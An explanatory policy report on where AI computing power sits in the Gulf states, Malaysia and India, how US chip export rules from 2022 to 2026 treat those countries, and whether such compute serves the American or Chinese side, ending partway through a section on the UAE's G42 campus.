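# AI computing power in the Gulf states, Southeast Asia and India, and which side of the US–China contest it serves

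## Compute in third countries, and how to tell who controls it

AI computing power, or compute, is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Most of the world's compute is in the United States, with a much smaller part in China. Companies and governments are now building large data centres full of American AI chips in other countries, above all the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India. The US government regards compute as a source of economic and military strength, so it restricts the sale of these chips to China and attaches conditions to their sale in many other countries. A third country, meaning one other than the United States and China that hosts compute, therefore has something both powers want. It is often unclear which power, if either, a given data centre serves.

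### What the chips do and where they come from

An AI model is a large set of numbers, and both training and using it consist mostly of multiplying tables of such numbers together. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* surveys the chips designed around this operation. Google's first chip of this kind ran neural networks 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor and used energy 80 times as efficiently. Nvidia dominates the market today, and AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design competing chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and that demand still exceeds supply. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, and it produces most public estimates of world compute. A data centre holds thousands of these chips in racks, connects them with fast cables so that many can work on one job,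 and supplies the electricity and cooling.

Developers need compute for training, inference and research. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the training of GPT-4 at about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Inference, or running a finished model, takes chip time for every answer, so a developer with more chips can serve more users or run more copies of the model. Research draws on the same supply of chips, because a laboratory tests many ideas at smaller scale before a large training run. David Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, counts the ability to run more experiments among the main benefits of scale.

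American companies design almost all of the leading AI chips, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates nearly every one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the remainder to Google and Amazon. Huawei holds a small but growing share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the compute Huawei will produce in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and projects that the figure will fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, which puts Huawei's production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States. The first estimate compares Huawei with Nvidia alone and the second with all US production, but the results are of the same order of magnitude.

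A government that wants a very large cluster in 2026 therefore has little choice but to buy American chips and wait for them. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the whole buildout and concludes that scarcity gives the United States more leverage over where chips go. Scarcity also gives Washington more reason to ask what each exported chip will be used for, since for now an American company could have used any chip sent to Riyadh at home.

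### Takeoff and the two-bloc model

A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise much faster than before. The research needs chips both to run the AI systems that write code, plan experiments and interpret the results, and to run the experiments themselves. In an ordinary laboratory, extra chips help only as long as people have ideas to test on them. Once models do much of the research, extra chips also run more AI researchers, and the better models that result make the next round of research faster on the same hardware.

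The strength of this loop is disputed, since good ideas may become harder to find and some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a laboratory has. The supply of chips would respond slowly because, as CNAS notes, additional manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A takeoff lasting months would therefore run largely on chips already installed in data centres, and it would matter a good deal who could use them.

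One simple way to model this kind of race is to split the world into two blocs, one led by the United States and one by China, add up the compute in each, and let each total drive that bloc's progress. Third-country compute does not fit neatly into either total. Suppose that U is the compute in the United States, C the compute in China and T the compute everywhere else. Then:

US bloc = U + aT

Chinese bloc = C + cT

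Here a is the fraction of third-country compute that serves the American side, c is the fraction that serves the Chinese side, and a + c cannot exceed 1. Leaving T out of a model amounts to setting both a and c to zero, which is a strong assumption about how the Gulf states, Malaysia and India would behave.

A block of compute in a third country can add to the US bloc, be neutral, or leak to China. It adds to the US bloc if American companies use it or could take it over when they needed it. It is neutral if the host country keeps it for its own purposes or if neither power can direct it. It leaks if it comes to serve Chinese developers by any route, lawful or not, whether through an ordinary cloud contract or a smuggled server. A country whose compute could plausibly fall into more than one of these categories is a swing holder.

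Much writing on the US–China contest assumes, without arguing for it, which side a data centre in a third country serves. CSIS describes export controls as half of a strategy in which the controls restrict China's supply of compute, while domestic industrial policy and international partnerships widen the absolute gap. On that account, a partner's data centre counts towards the American side's compute as soon as it opens. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead and one in which China competes near the frontier. The difference between them depends largely on Chinese firms' access to compute, so a data centre in Malaysia matters mainly as a possible source of supply for China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and argues for tighter controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Both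 concerns can apply to the same data centre, since it can add to the American side's compute and also supply Chinese firms.

### Five tests of control

No statistic measures a and c directly, so an analyst has to infer them from facts about particular data centres. Five questions cover most of the facts that matter: where the chips are, who owns them, who operates them, who uses them, and who can cut them off.

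A data centre's location determines whose courts, police and electricity grid it depends on, but is only a partial guide to who controls it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the activities of firms headquartered in a country from the activities that take place on its soil, and the two often differ. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. They caution that neither kind of connection establishes government control by itself.

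The owner of the chips can sell them, move them (if export rules allow) and decide in the long run who uses them. But owners and users are often different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset of who owns the world's leading chips, warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Anthropic, for instance, runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Peake.

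The operator is the company that runs the machines day to day. It holds the administrator accounts, admits customers and sees at least some of what they do. An owner with no experience of large clusters will often hire an operator from abroad, so the people who could enforce a restriction on Chinese customers work for the operator rather than the owner.

Use is the test that bears most directly on the two-bloc model, since chips advance the work of whoever runs jobs on them. It is also the hardest to observe, because customers can rent chips over a network without ever holding them, which is known as remote access. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper whose data Epoch AI now maintains, notes that location does not necessarily determine who uses a system, because so many systems are available through the cloud. In May 2026, before that November's US rule on remote access, the Carnegie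 Endowment (2026) described two gaps in the controls: Chinese firms could rent chips in foreign data centres and in data centres inside the United States. Carnegie argued that closing only the foreign gap would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States instead. A strict count would therefore subtract the computing power they rent there from U, as well as dividing up T.

Several parties may be able to cut off a data centre, at different speeds. An operator can close a customer's account in minutes. The host government can stop the electricity or send in the police. The US government can put legal pressure on any American company involved and refuse the next export licence, which is its case-by-case permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer. The installed chips will keep running in the meantime, but the site will decline if it loses spare parts and software support. Being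 able to cut off a data centre also doesn't mean being able to use it. If Washington can deny a cluster to China but cannot turn it over to an American laboratory, the compute is neutral, and counting it as American overstates the American share.

An invented case shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose that a third country's state investment company pays for a 100-megawatt data centre in its own capital and buys the chips. It hires an American cloud company to run the site. The American company rents the whole capacity for two years to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. (Whether US rules would allow such a rental depends on its date.)

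| Test | Answer in the invented case | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the chips stand? | In the third country | Neutral |
| Who owns them? | The host state's investment company | Neutral |
| Who operates them? | An American cloud company | United States |
| Who uses them? | A Chinese developer, through a subsidiary | China |
| Who can cut them off? | The American operator, under pressure from Washington if need be, and the host government | United States, with a host veto |

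A database that sorts chips by location or by owner would list this data centre under the host country, but for two years every model it produces is Chinese. If an American laboratory takes over the lease in the third year, the same chips will contribute to the American side instead. If a crisis breaks out halfway through the Chinese tenant's lease, the operator may cut the tenant off within the hour, and the host government then decides whether anyone else gets access. Use is the best guide to which bloc benefits in ordinary times, but in a takeoff or a confrontation the power to cut off access could override every contract, so that power should then get more emphasis.

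### Counting compute: processing performance and power

The US export rules need a measure of a chip's power that does not depend on its brand name. The measure they use is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Halving it roughly doubles the chip's speed, but multiplying speed by bit length cancels that gain, so a manufacturer cannot raise a chip's TPP merely by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still the standard point of comparison, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,980 trillion, which gives the same result. Where the results differ between bit lengths, the rules use the highest.

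Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents, which express every chip's processing power as a multiple of the H100's. Like TPP, this measure ignores memory speed, so it can understate a chip's usefulness. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the export rules of October 2023, has a TPP of only about 2,400, roughly 15% of the H200's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, and these count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving models to users.

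The same problem affects comparisons between chip generations. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about level with the older H200 on many inference jobs, up to five times better on the inference jobs that suit them most, and about 1.5 times better for training when whole clusters are compared. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer index that includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain compute grew 2.6-fold. TPP is therefore a fair guide to training capacity but a poorer guide to the capacity for running large numbers of AI researchers in a takeoff.

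Data centre announcements usually give megawatts rather than TPP or chip counts, so the reader has to convert. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, announced a plan in October 2026 that helps with this conversion because it lists up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 Nvidia chips (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026).

84,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kilowatts per chip

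1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 3.1 kilowatts per chip ≈ 320,000 chips per gigawatt

The 3.1 kilowatts include the chip and its share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking around it. They may also include its share of the cooling, since announcements seldom specify whether a figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole site.

The ratio also varies by chip generation, as in the Humain plan. Its first phase pairs 14 megawatts with about 6,000 B300 chips, or 2.3 kilowatts each. The later phase pairs 70 megawatts with about 21,000 chips of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, or 3.3 kilowatts each. At those rates, a gigawatt site would hold some 430,000 B300s or 300,000 Vera Rubin chips. The Vera Rubin site would still have considerably more compute, because each chip does much more work.

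For that reason, a chip count from this conversion is not a count of H100-equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents and its power needs at over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, nearly five times the 320,000 above, mostly because one modern chip counts as several H100s. Dividing a Gulf campus's chip count by a world total in H100-equivalents therefore makes the campus look several times too small.

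Planned capacity is also different from working capacity. Humain scheduled its first B300 chips for the last quarter of 2026 and the Vera Rubin systems for 2027. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that chips may take more time to install and bring online after they arrive.

### How the world's compute divides

The best current estimate of where AI compute is located is Epoch AI's, dated 27 October 2026. It combines customs records with data on Chinese production and finds that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for everywhere else. Trade data can reveal where the chips go because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a finished part. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report from Taipei on the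 same work, adds that the US share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, well above its share of compute, because it depends more on weaker chips.

Counting compute by owner gives a similar picture. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This 71% does not confirm the 72%, because the two figures cover partly different sets of chips. The ownership figure includes chips that the five companies keep in Ireland, Malaysia or India, and it excludes chips in the United States that belong to other American firms.

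| Date of estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Location of compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| First half of 2026 | Location of newly acquired compute only | 78% | 22% together with everyone else | |
| End of 2025 | Ownership by five American hyperscalers | 71% | 29% across all other owners, American ones included | |
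| May 2025 | Location of known large clusters | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |

The last row, Epoch AI's count of known clusters from May 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. It included only systems that researchers could identify from public information, and China discloses little. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Customs records avoid some of this problem, but a shipment's declared destination may not be its final one. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. An error on that scale would matter much more to the Chinese share than to the American one.

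The remaining 18% covers everywhere outside the US and China, including Europe, Japan and South Korea, so the Gulf states, Southeast Asia and India together account for only part of it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which runs to 2031, counts Europe separately and projects that the other countries will overtake it, with around 11% of world compute between them.

These shares go out of date quickly because the total is growing fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a country that held 1% of world compute and then stopped buying would hold about 0.3% a year later. Stanford's report gives a total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Liang (2026), using Epoch AI's data, reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 the 60 or so largest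 AI data centres alone accounted for about 12 million, or 27% of deployed compute. Those figures imply a total near 44 million, but the 12 million appears to include sites still under construction, so the total in operation was probably lower.

None of these estimates measures how the compute is used. Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, although it expects their share to rise within a few years. Much of the American 72% is therefore used for something other than frontier AI research, and in a takeoff its owners could redirect it by changing their own priorities. Redirecting chips in Abu Dhabi or Johor might require the consent of a foreign owner, a foreign government, or both.

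## American chip export rules for third countries, 2022 to mid-2026

The US government has the most control over a foreign data centre before the chips are shipped, when it can still block their export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which sales need permission. Between 2022 and mid-2026, it changed its policy towards the Gulf states, Malaysia and India several times. From May 2025 to November 2026, the written rules also differed from those BIS enforced.

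### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to an Nvidia chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a Malaysian data centre, even if the chip never enters the United States. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. The leading AI chips meet that test because engineers design them with American software and TSMC makes them partly on American machines.

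The export rules apply only to chips above a performance threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) defines the main category as data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, plus some weaker chips with high performance for their area. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. A second category for weaker chips starts at a TPP of 2,400, just above that of the H20.

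BIS regulates exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A company in Johor may therefore need Washington's approval to sell an Nvidia server to another company there. But a customer who rented the same server over a network received no shipment, so these controls did not ordinarily apply.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on the destination's country group. Group A:5 contains close partners. The D groups contain countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1) or missile technology (D:4), or that are under arms embargoes (D:5). China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are in D:5. When the chip controls reached the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were in D:4, India was in A:5, and Malaysia was in none of these groups. If a sale needs a licence, BIS and other departments review the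 application under a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case by case.

### From China to the Gulf, 2022–2023

The October 2022 controls required a licence to send advanced chips to China. BIS argued that even small numbers of chips could help the Chinese military design weapons and improve surveillance, so the requirement applied to any quantity.

A year later BIS tightened the performance thresholds and extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, except those also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. This brought in the Gulf states but left out Malaysia and India. From 17 November 2023, BIS also required a licence for any buyer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the controls just by ordering chips through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, although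 a locally owned company there could still buy them without a licence.

In October 2024 BIS extended "validated end user" status to data centres in countries to which chip exports required a licence. An operator that passed a security review could then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to replace these partial controls with a worldwide system. The Framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with large exceptions. It also introduced controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

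The rule divided the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners. Ten were members of the European Union (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies headquartered in the top tier could generally buy chips for use there without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom tier was Macau and group D:5, where a presumption of denial applied. All other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India, were in the middle tier. India was there despite being in group A:5, because BIS drew up the list of partners separately from the country groups.

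For a middle-tier country, the basic limit was a total of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 per H100 ≈ 50,000 H100s

Because the limit was set in TPP, it allowed fewer chips as chips became more powerful. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same allocation would have covered only about 22,000 B200s. Humain's October 2026 plan for about 27,000 even newer chips would have exceeded Saudi Arabia's entire basic allocation.

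There were several ways to raise or avoid the country cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet published with the rule, explains that a government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Small orders did not count against the cap. Under this exemption, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if the seller shipped directly to it and notified BIS. The White House expected the exemption to cover the overwhelming majority of orders, mostly from universities, hospitals and research organisations. The total could still be large, since 30 separate buyers could together have received about 50,000 H100s a year.

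Larger projects depended on two schemes for approved operators. A company from any middle-tier country could apply to become a National Validated End User, with a separate chip allocation for each country where it built. A company from the United States or one of the 18 partners could apply to become a Universal Validated End User and build in most of the world under a single approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips sent to either kind of operator would not count against the host country's cap.

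| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit (TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with a government agreement | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National approved operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National approved operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

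BIS set the national operators' allocations to keep each operator about 12 months behind the cluster size that BIS expected frontier training to need.

Universal operators could place no more than 25% of their own AI compute outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have placed up to 140,000 of them in Malaysia and up to 500,000 across all middle-tier countries, but would have had to keep at least a million in the United States. The 140,000 in Malaysia would have been nearly three times the country's basic allocation, and would not have counted against it.

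The rule therefore affected who would own compute in Malaysia or the Gulf more than it limited the total. A local company without approved status had to share 50,000 H100s with every other such buyer in the country, while an approved American hyperscaler could install several times that many across the region. If different companies owned and operated a site, both needed approved status. In the two-bloc model, BIS was trying to raise a, the share of foreign compute that serves the American side, and to keep c, the Chinese share, close to zero.

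### The objections, and the decision not to enforce

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and critics campaigned against it in the months before then. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risk, calls Nvidia the most notable AI company to speak out. Nvidia stood to lose sales under any cap, so its opposition is weak evidence that the rule was bad for the United States.

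The diplomatic objection is stronger. The list of 18 partners left out Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 European Union members. Poland, a NATO ally, received the same basic allocation as Saudi Arabia.

Two days before the compliance date, the new administration accepted both complaints. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

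On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents aimed more directly at China. The first warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series. The warning rests on the foreign direct product rule, because Huawei's chips probably also depend on American technology. The second covered the use of American chips to train or run Chinese models. Foreign companies that train models for Chinese parties with military or weapons uses could be put on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, even if they broke no export rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The third listed warning signs of diversion, the movement of chips to a user or place that the export rules forbid.

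The promised replacement did not appear. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Freifeld (2026) reports for Reuters that, under one idea in the plan, a foreign country might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees for exports of 200,000 chips or more. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. The Biden rule had exempted close allies from most restrictions, but under this draft even allies would have had to negotiate their largest purchases.

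In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the press release in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) and concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion. An exporter that shipped a large order to an Indian company without a licence was therefore relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule rather than on the regulations. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

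### What exporters had to follow until autumn 2026

In practice, the rules were close to those of 2023. BIS enforced licence requirements for destinations that had needed a licence before the Diffusion Rule, and for buyers anywhere with Chinese parent companies.

| Country | Relevant group in 2023 | Tier in the Diffusion Rule | Licence enforced for a locally owned buyer, June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
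| United Arab Emirates | D:4 | Middle | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | D:4 | Middle | Yes |
| Malaysia | None of those above | Middle | No |
| India | A:5 | Middle | No |

The last column assumes that the buyer is not blacklisted and that the seller knows of no forbidden use. A new BIS rule changed the UAE's position in July 2026 by giving the Emirati company G42 licence-free access, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

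A drafting problem had made it unclear whether exports to buyers with Chinese parent companies still needed a licence. That requirement dated from 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it into the new worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether the older one had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the older requirement still applied in every destination outside the United States. In June BIS added that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to investigate who ultimately owns each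 customer, wherever the customer operates.

The guidance had two limits that matter for Southeast Asia. First, it did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using chips they already had. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that this included chips that had arrived without a required licence. Second, the guidance covered only who received the hardware, so a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still buy servers without a licence and rent them to a Chinese developer, unless some other restriction applied to the customer or its purpose.

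The Bureau of Industry and Security kept these restrictions on Chinese companies abroad but relaxed the rules for some sales to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from them. Shipments of a given product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its remote users.

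The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the country first. A 25% tariff announced at the same time covers chips with the H200's specifications, according to Pillsbury. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers in third countries. From January 2026, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips at its subsidiary in Johor. The detailed conditions BIS attached to direct sales may justify this difference, but the difference still undermines any claim that the overseas controls exist to keep H200-class chips from Chinese developers altogether.

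### The AI exports programme and Pax Silica

The Trump administration promoted American technology abroad alongside these controls. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models, software and security under its American AI Exports Program. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) interprets the programme as one half of a dual policy, in which Washington reviews access to advanced chips more closely while exporting complete American systems and their security standards. The draft chip rule was withdrawn a few days before the invitation, which left the promotional half of the policy further advanced than the restrictive half.

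Pax Silica is the diplomatic counterpart. The State Department launched this initiative in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from a Washington think tank, counts seven signatories to its declaration at the launch and 25 by August 2026:

- **Founding signatories:** Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.
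- **Later signatories in Europe:** Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal and Sweden.
- **Later signatories in Asia and the Gulf:** India, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.
- **Later signatories in Latin America:** Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay.

The European Commission also signed for the European Union in June. ITIF counts 35 signatories to a separate, looser AI Opportunity Statement.

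The UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026 and India signed in February, but Saudi Arabia and Malaysia have not. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026) notes that Malaysia instead reached a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 that includes provisions on critical minerals. The declaration is not binding and does not grant export licences. The UAE still needed licences for six months after signing, while India had not needed them even before it signed.

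A smaller group has since made a commitment closer to export control. In November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to strengthen efforts against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are again absent. This leaves Washington with fewer formal commitments to cite if a dispute arises over the use of chips there, though it doesn't show that either country prefers China.

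### Restrict supply or sell widely

The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted other countries to use American technology. The Biden White House wrote that it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and the Trump administration promised to share AI with trusted countries. They disagreed about how many chips to allow abroad and on what conditions.

The case for restricting supply depends on four premises:

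1. Developers with larger clusters can train better models, so a lead in compute helps to preserve a lead in AI.
2. The United States and its partners control most of the supply of leading chips.
3. Chips abroad are more exposed to theft, smuggling and use by Chinese companies than chips at home.
4. Buyers who cannot get American chips cannot get comparable ones elsewhere in large numbers.

The case for selling widely has a different set:

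1. Other governments will build AI data centres with whatever chips they can get.
2. If the United States refuses to sell, Huawei will fill the gap.
3. Customers who build on one supplier's chips and software find it expensive to switch.
4. Security conditions can keep leakage to China at a tolerable level.

Some of these premises are compatible. Large clusters can be strategically important, and customers can also be reluctant to switch suppliers, because moving from Nvidia to Huawei means rewriting and retesting software. A customer's dependence on Nvidia's software brings the United States revenue and influence, but it does not by itself let an American laboratory use the customer's chips.

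The evidence on leakage does not fully support either side. Epoch AI's estimate of the scale of smuggling into China suggests that leakage is a real danger. But the smuggling took place while licence requirements for China were in force, so rules are not enough without inspections and investigators.

The two cases directly contradict each other on whether Huawei could replace American suppliers. Published estimates cover Huawei's output much better than its foreign sales, but output sets a ceiling on exports from new production. Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress both put Huawei's 2026 production at no more than a few per cent of the American level. A B300 does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100 on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so the Institute's range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents converts as follows:

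62,000 × 2.5 ≈ 155,000 H100-equivalents

160,000 × 2.5 = 400,000 H100-equivalents

Huawei's entire 2026 output could fill the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for three to eight countries. A single national operator's 2027 allocation of 320,000 H100s would use up most or all of that output. Exporting it all would leave Chinese developers with none of Huawei's new chips, though they are already so short of compute that they buy Nvidia's weaker chips and rent servers abroad. Other Chinese manufacturers would add to the total, but Huawei is the largest. Huawei would therefore not fill the gap in 2026, at least for campuses of hundreds of megawatts.

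It is more plausible for small projects, such as a government buying a few thousand chips for public services. Beijing might accept some shortage at home to win such a customer. Huawei's output could also grow. Epoch AI's projection that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia assumes it has no access to foreign memory chips, and whether that holds depends partly on how well the United States enforces its separate controls on memory. Selling more Nvidia chips would also do little to stop countries from adopting Chinese AI, since anyone can run China's open-weight models on those chips.

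Scarcity changes the calculation for both suppliers. If the total number of American chips is fixed, moving one unit of compute from the United States to a third country has these effects:

Change in the US bloc = −1 + a

Change in the Chinese bloc = +c

Suppose a company sends 100,000 chips to a foreign campus where American customers use 80% of the capacity, Chinese customers use 5% and the host country uses the rest. The American side loses the use of 20,000 chips and the Chinese side gains the use of 5,000. Each chip that Huawei exports likewise reduces the compute available to China, unless Chinese developers rent it back. During a short AI takeoff, a large Huawei sale to the Gulf could therefore leave China with less compute, even if it gained diplomatic influence.

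This calculation assumes that the exported chips could otherwise have run in the United States. If American sites have run out of electricity or grid connections, chips sent to a country with spare power may add to the compute available to American companies, provided those companies rent the capacity. The argument for selling is then much stronger and doesn't depend on Huawei.

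## The United Arab Emirates: the Abu Dhabi campus and its conditions

The largest test of the argument about spare electricity is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is building a campus for up to 5 gigawatts of AI data centres, mostly for American customers. Since 2025 the US government has let chips into the project in stages, in return for investment and a break with Chinese suppliers. By early December 2026 the UAE had much wider legal access to American chips than a year before, but no one had publicly confirmed that the campus's first data centre was running.

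### G42's break with Huawei

G42 builds data centres and sells cloud computing, partly through its subsidiary Core42. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

G42 once used Huawei equipment, and American officials feared that technology sold to the UAE would reach China. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 removed the Huawei equipment and moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* reports that the Biden administration required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers, and describes the deal as an inspiration for the AI Diffusion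 Rule.

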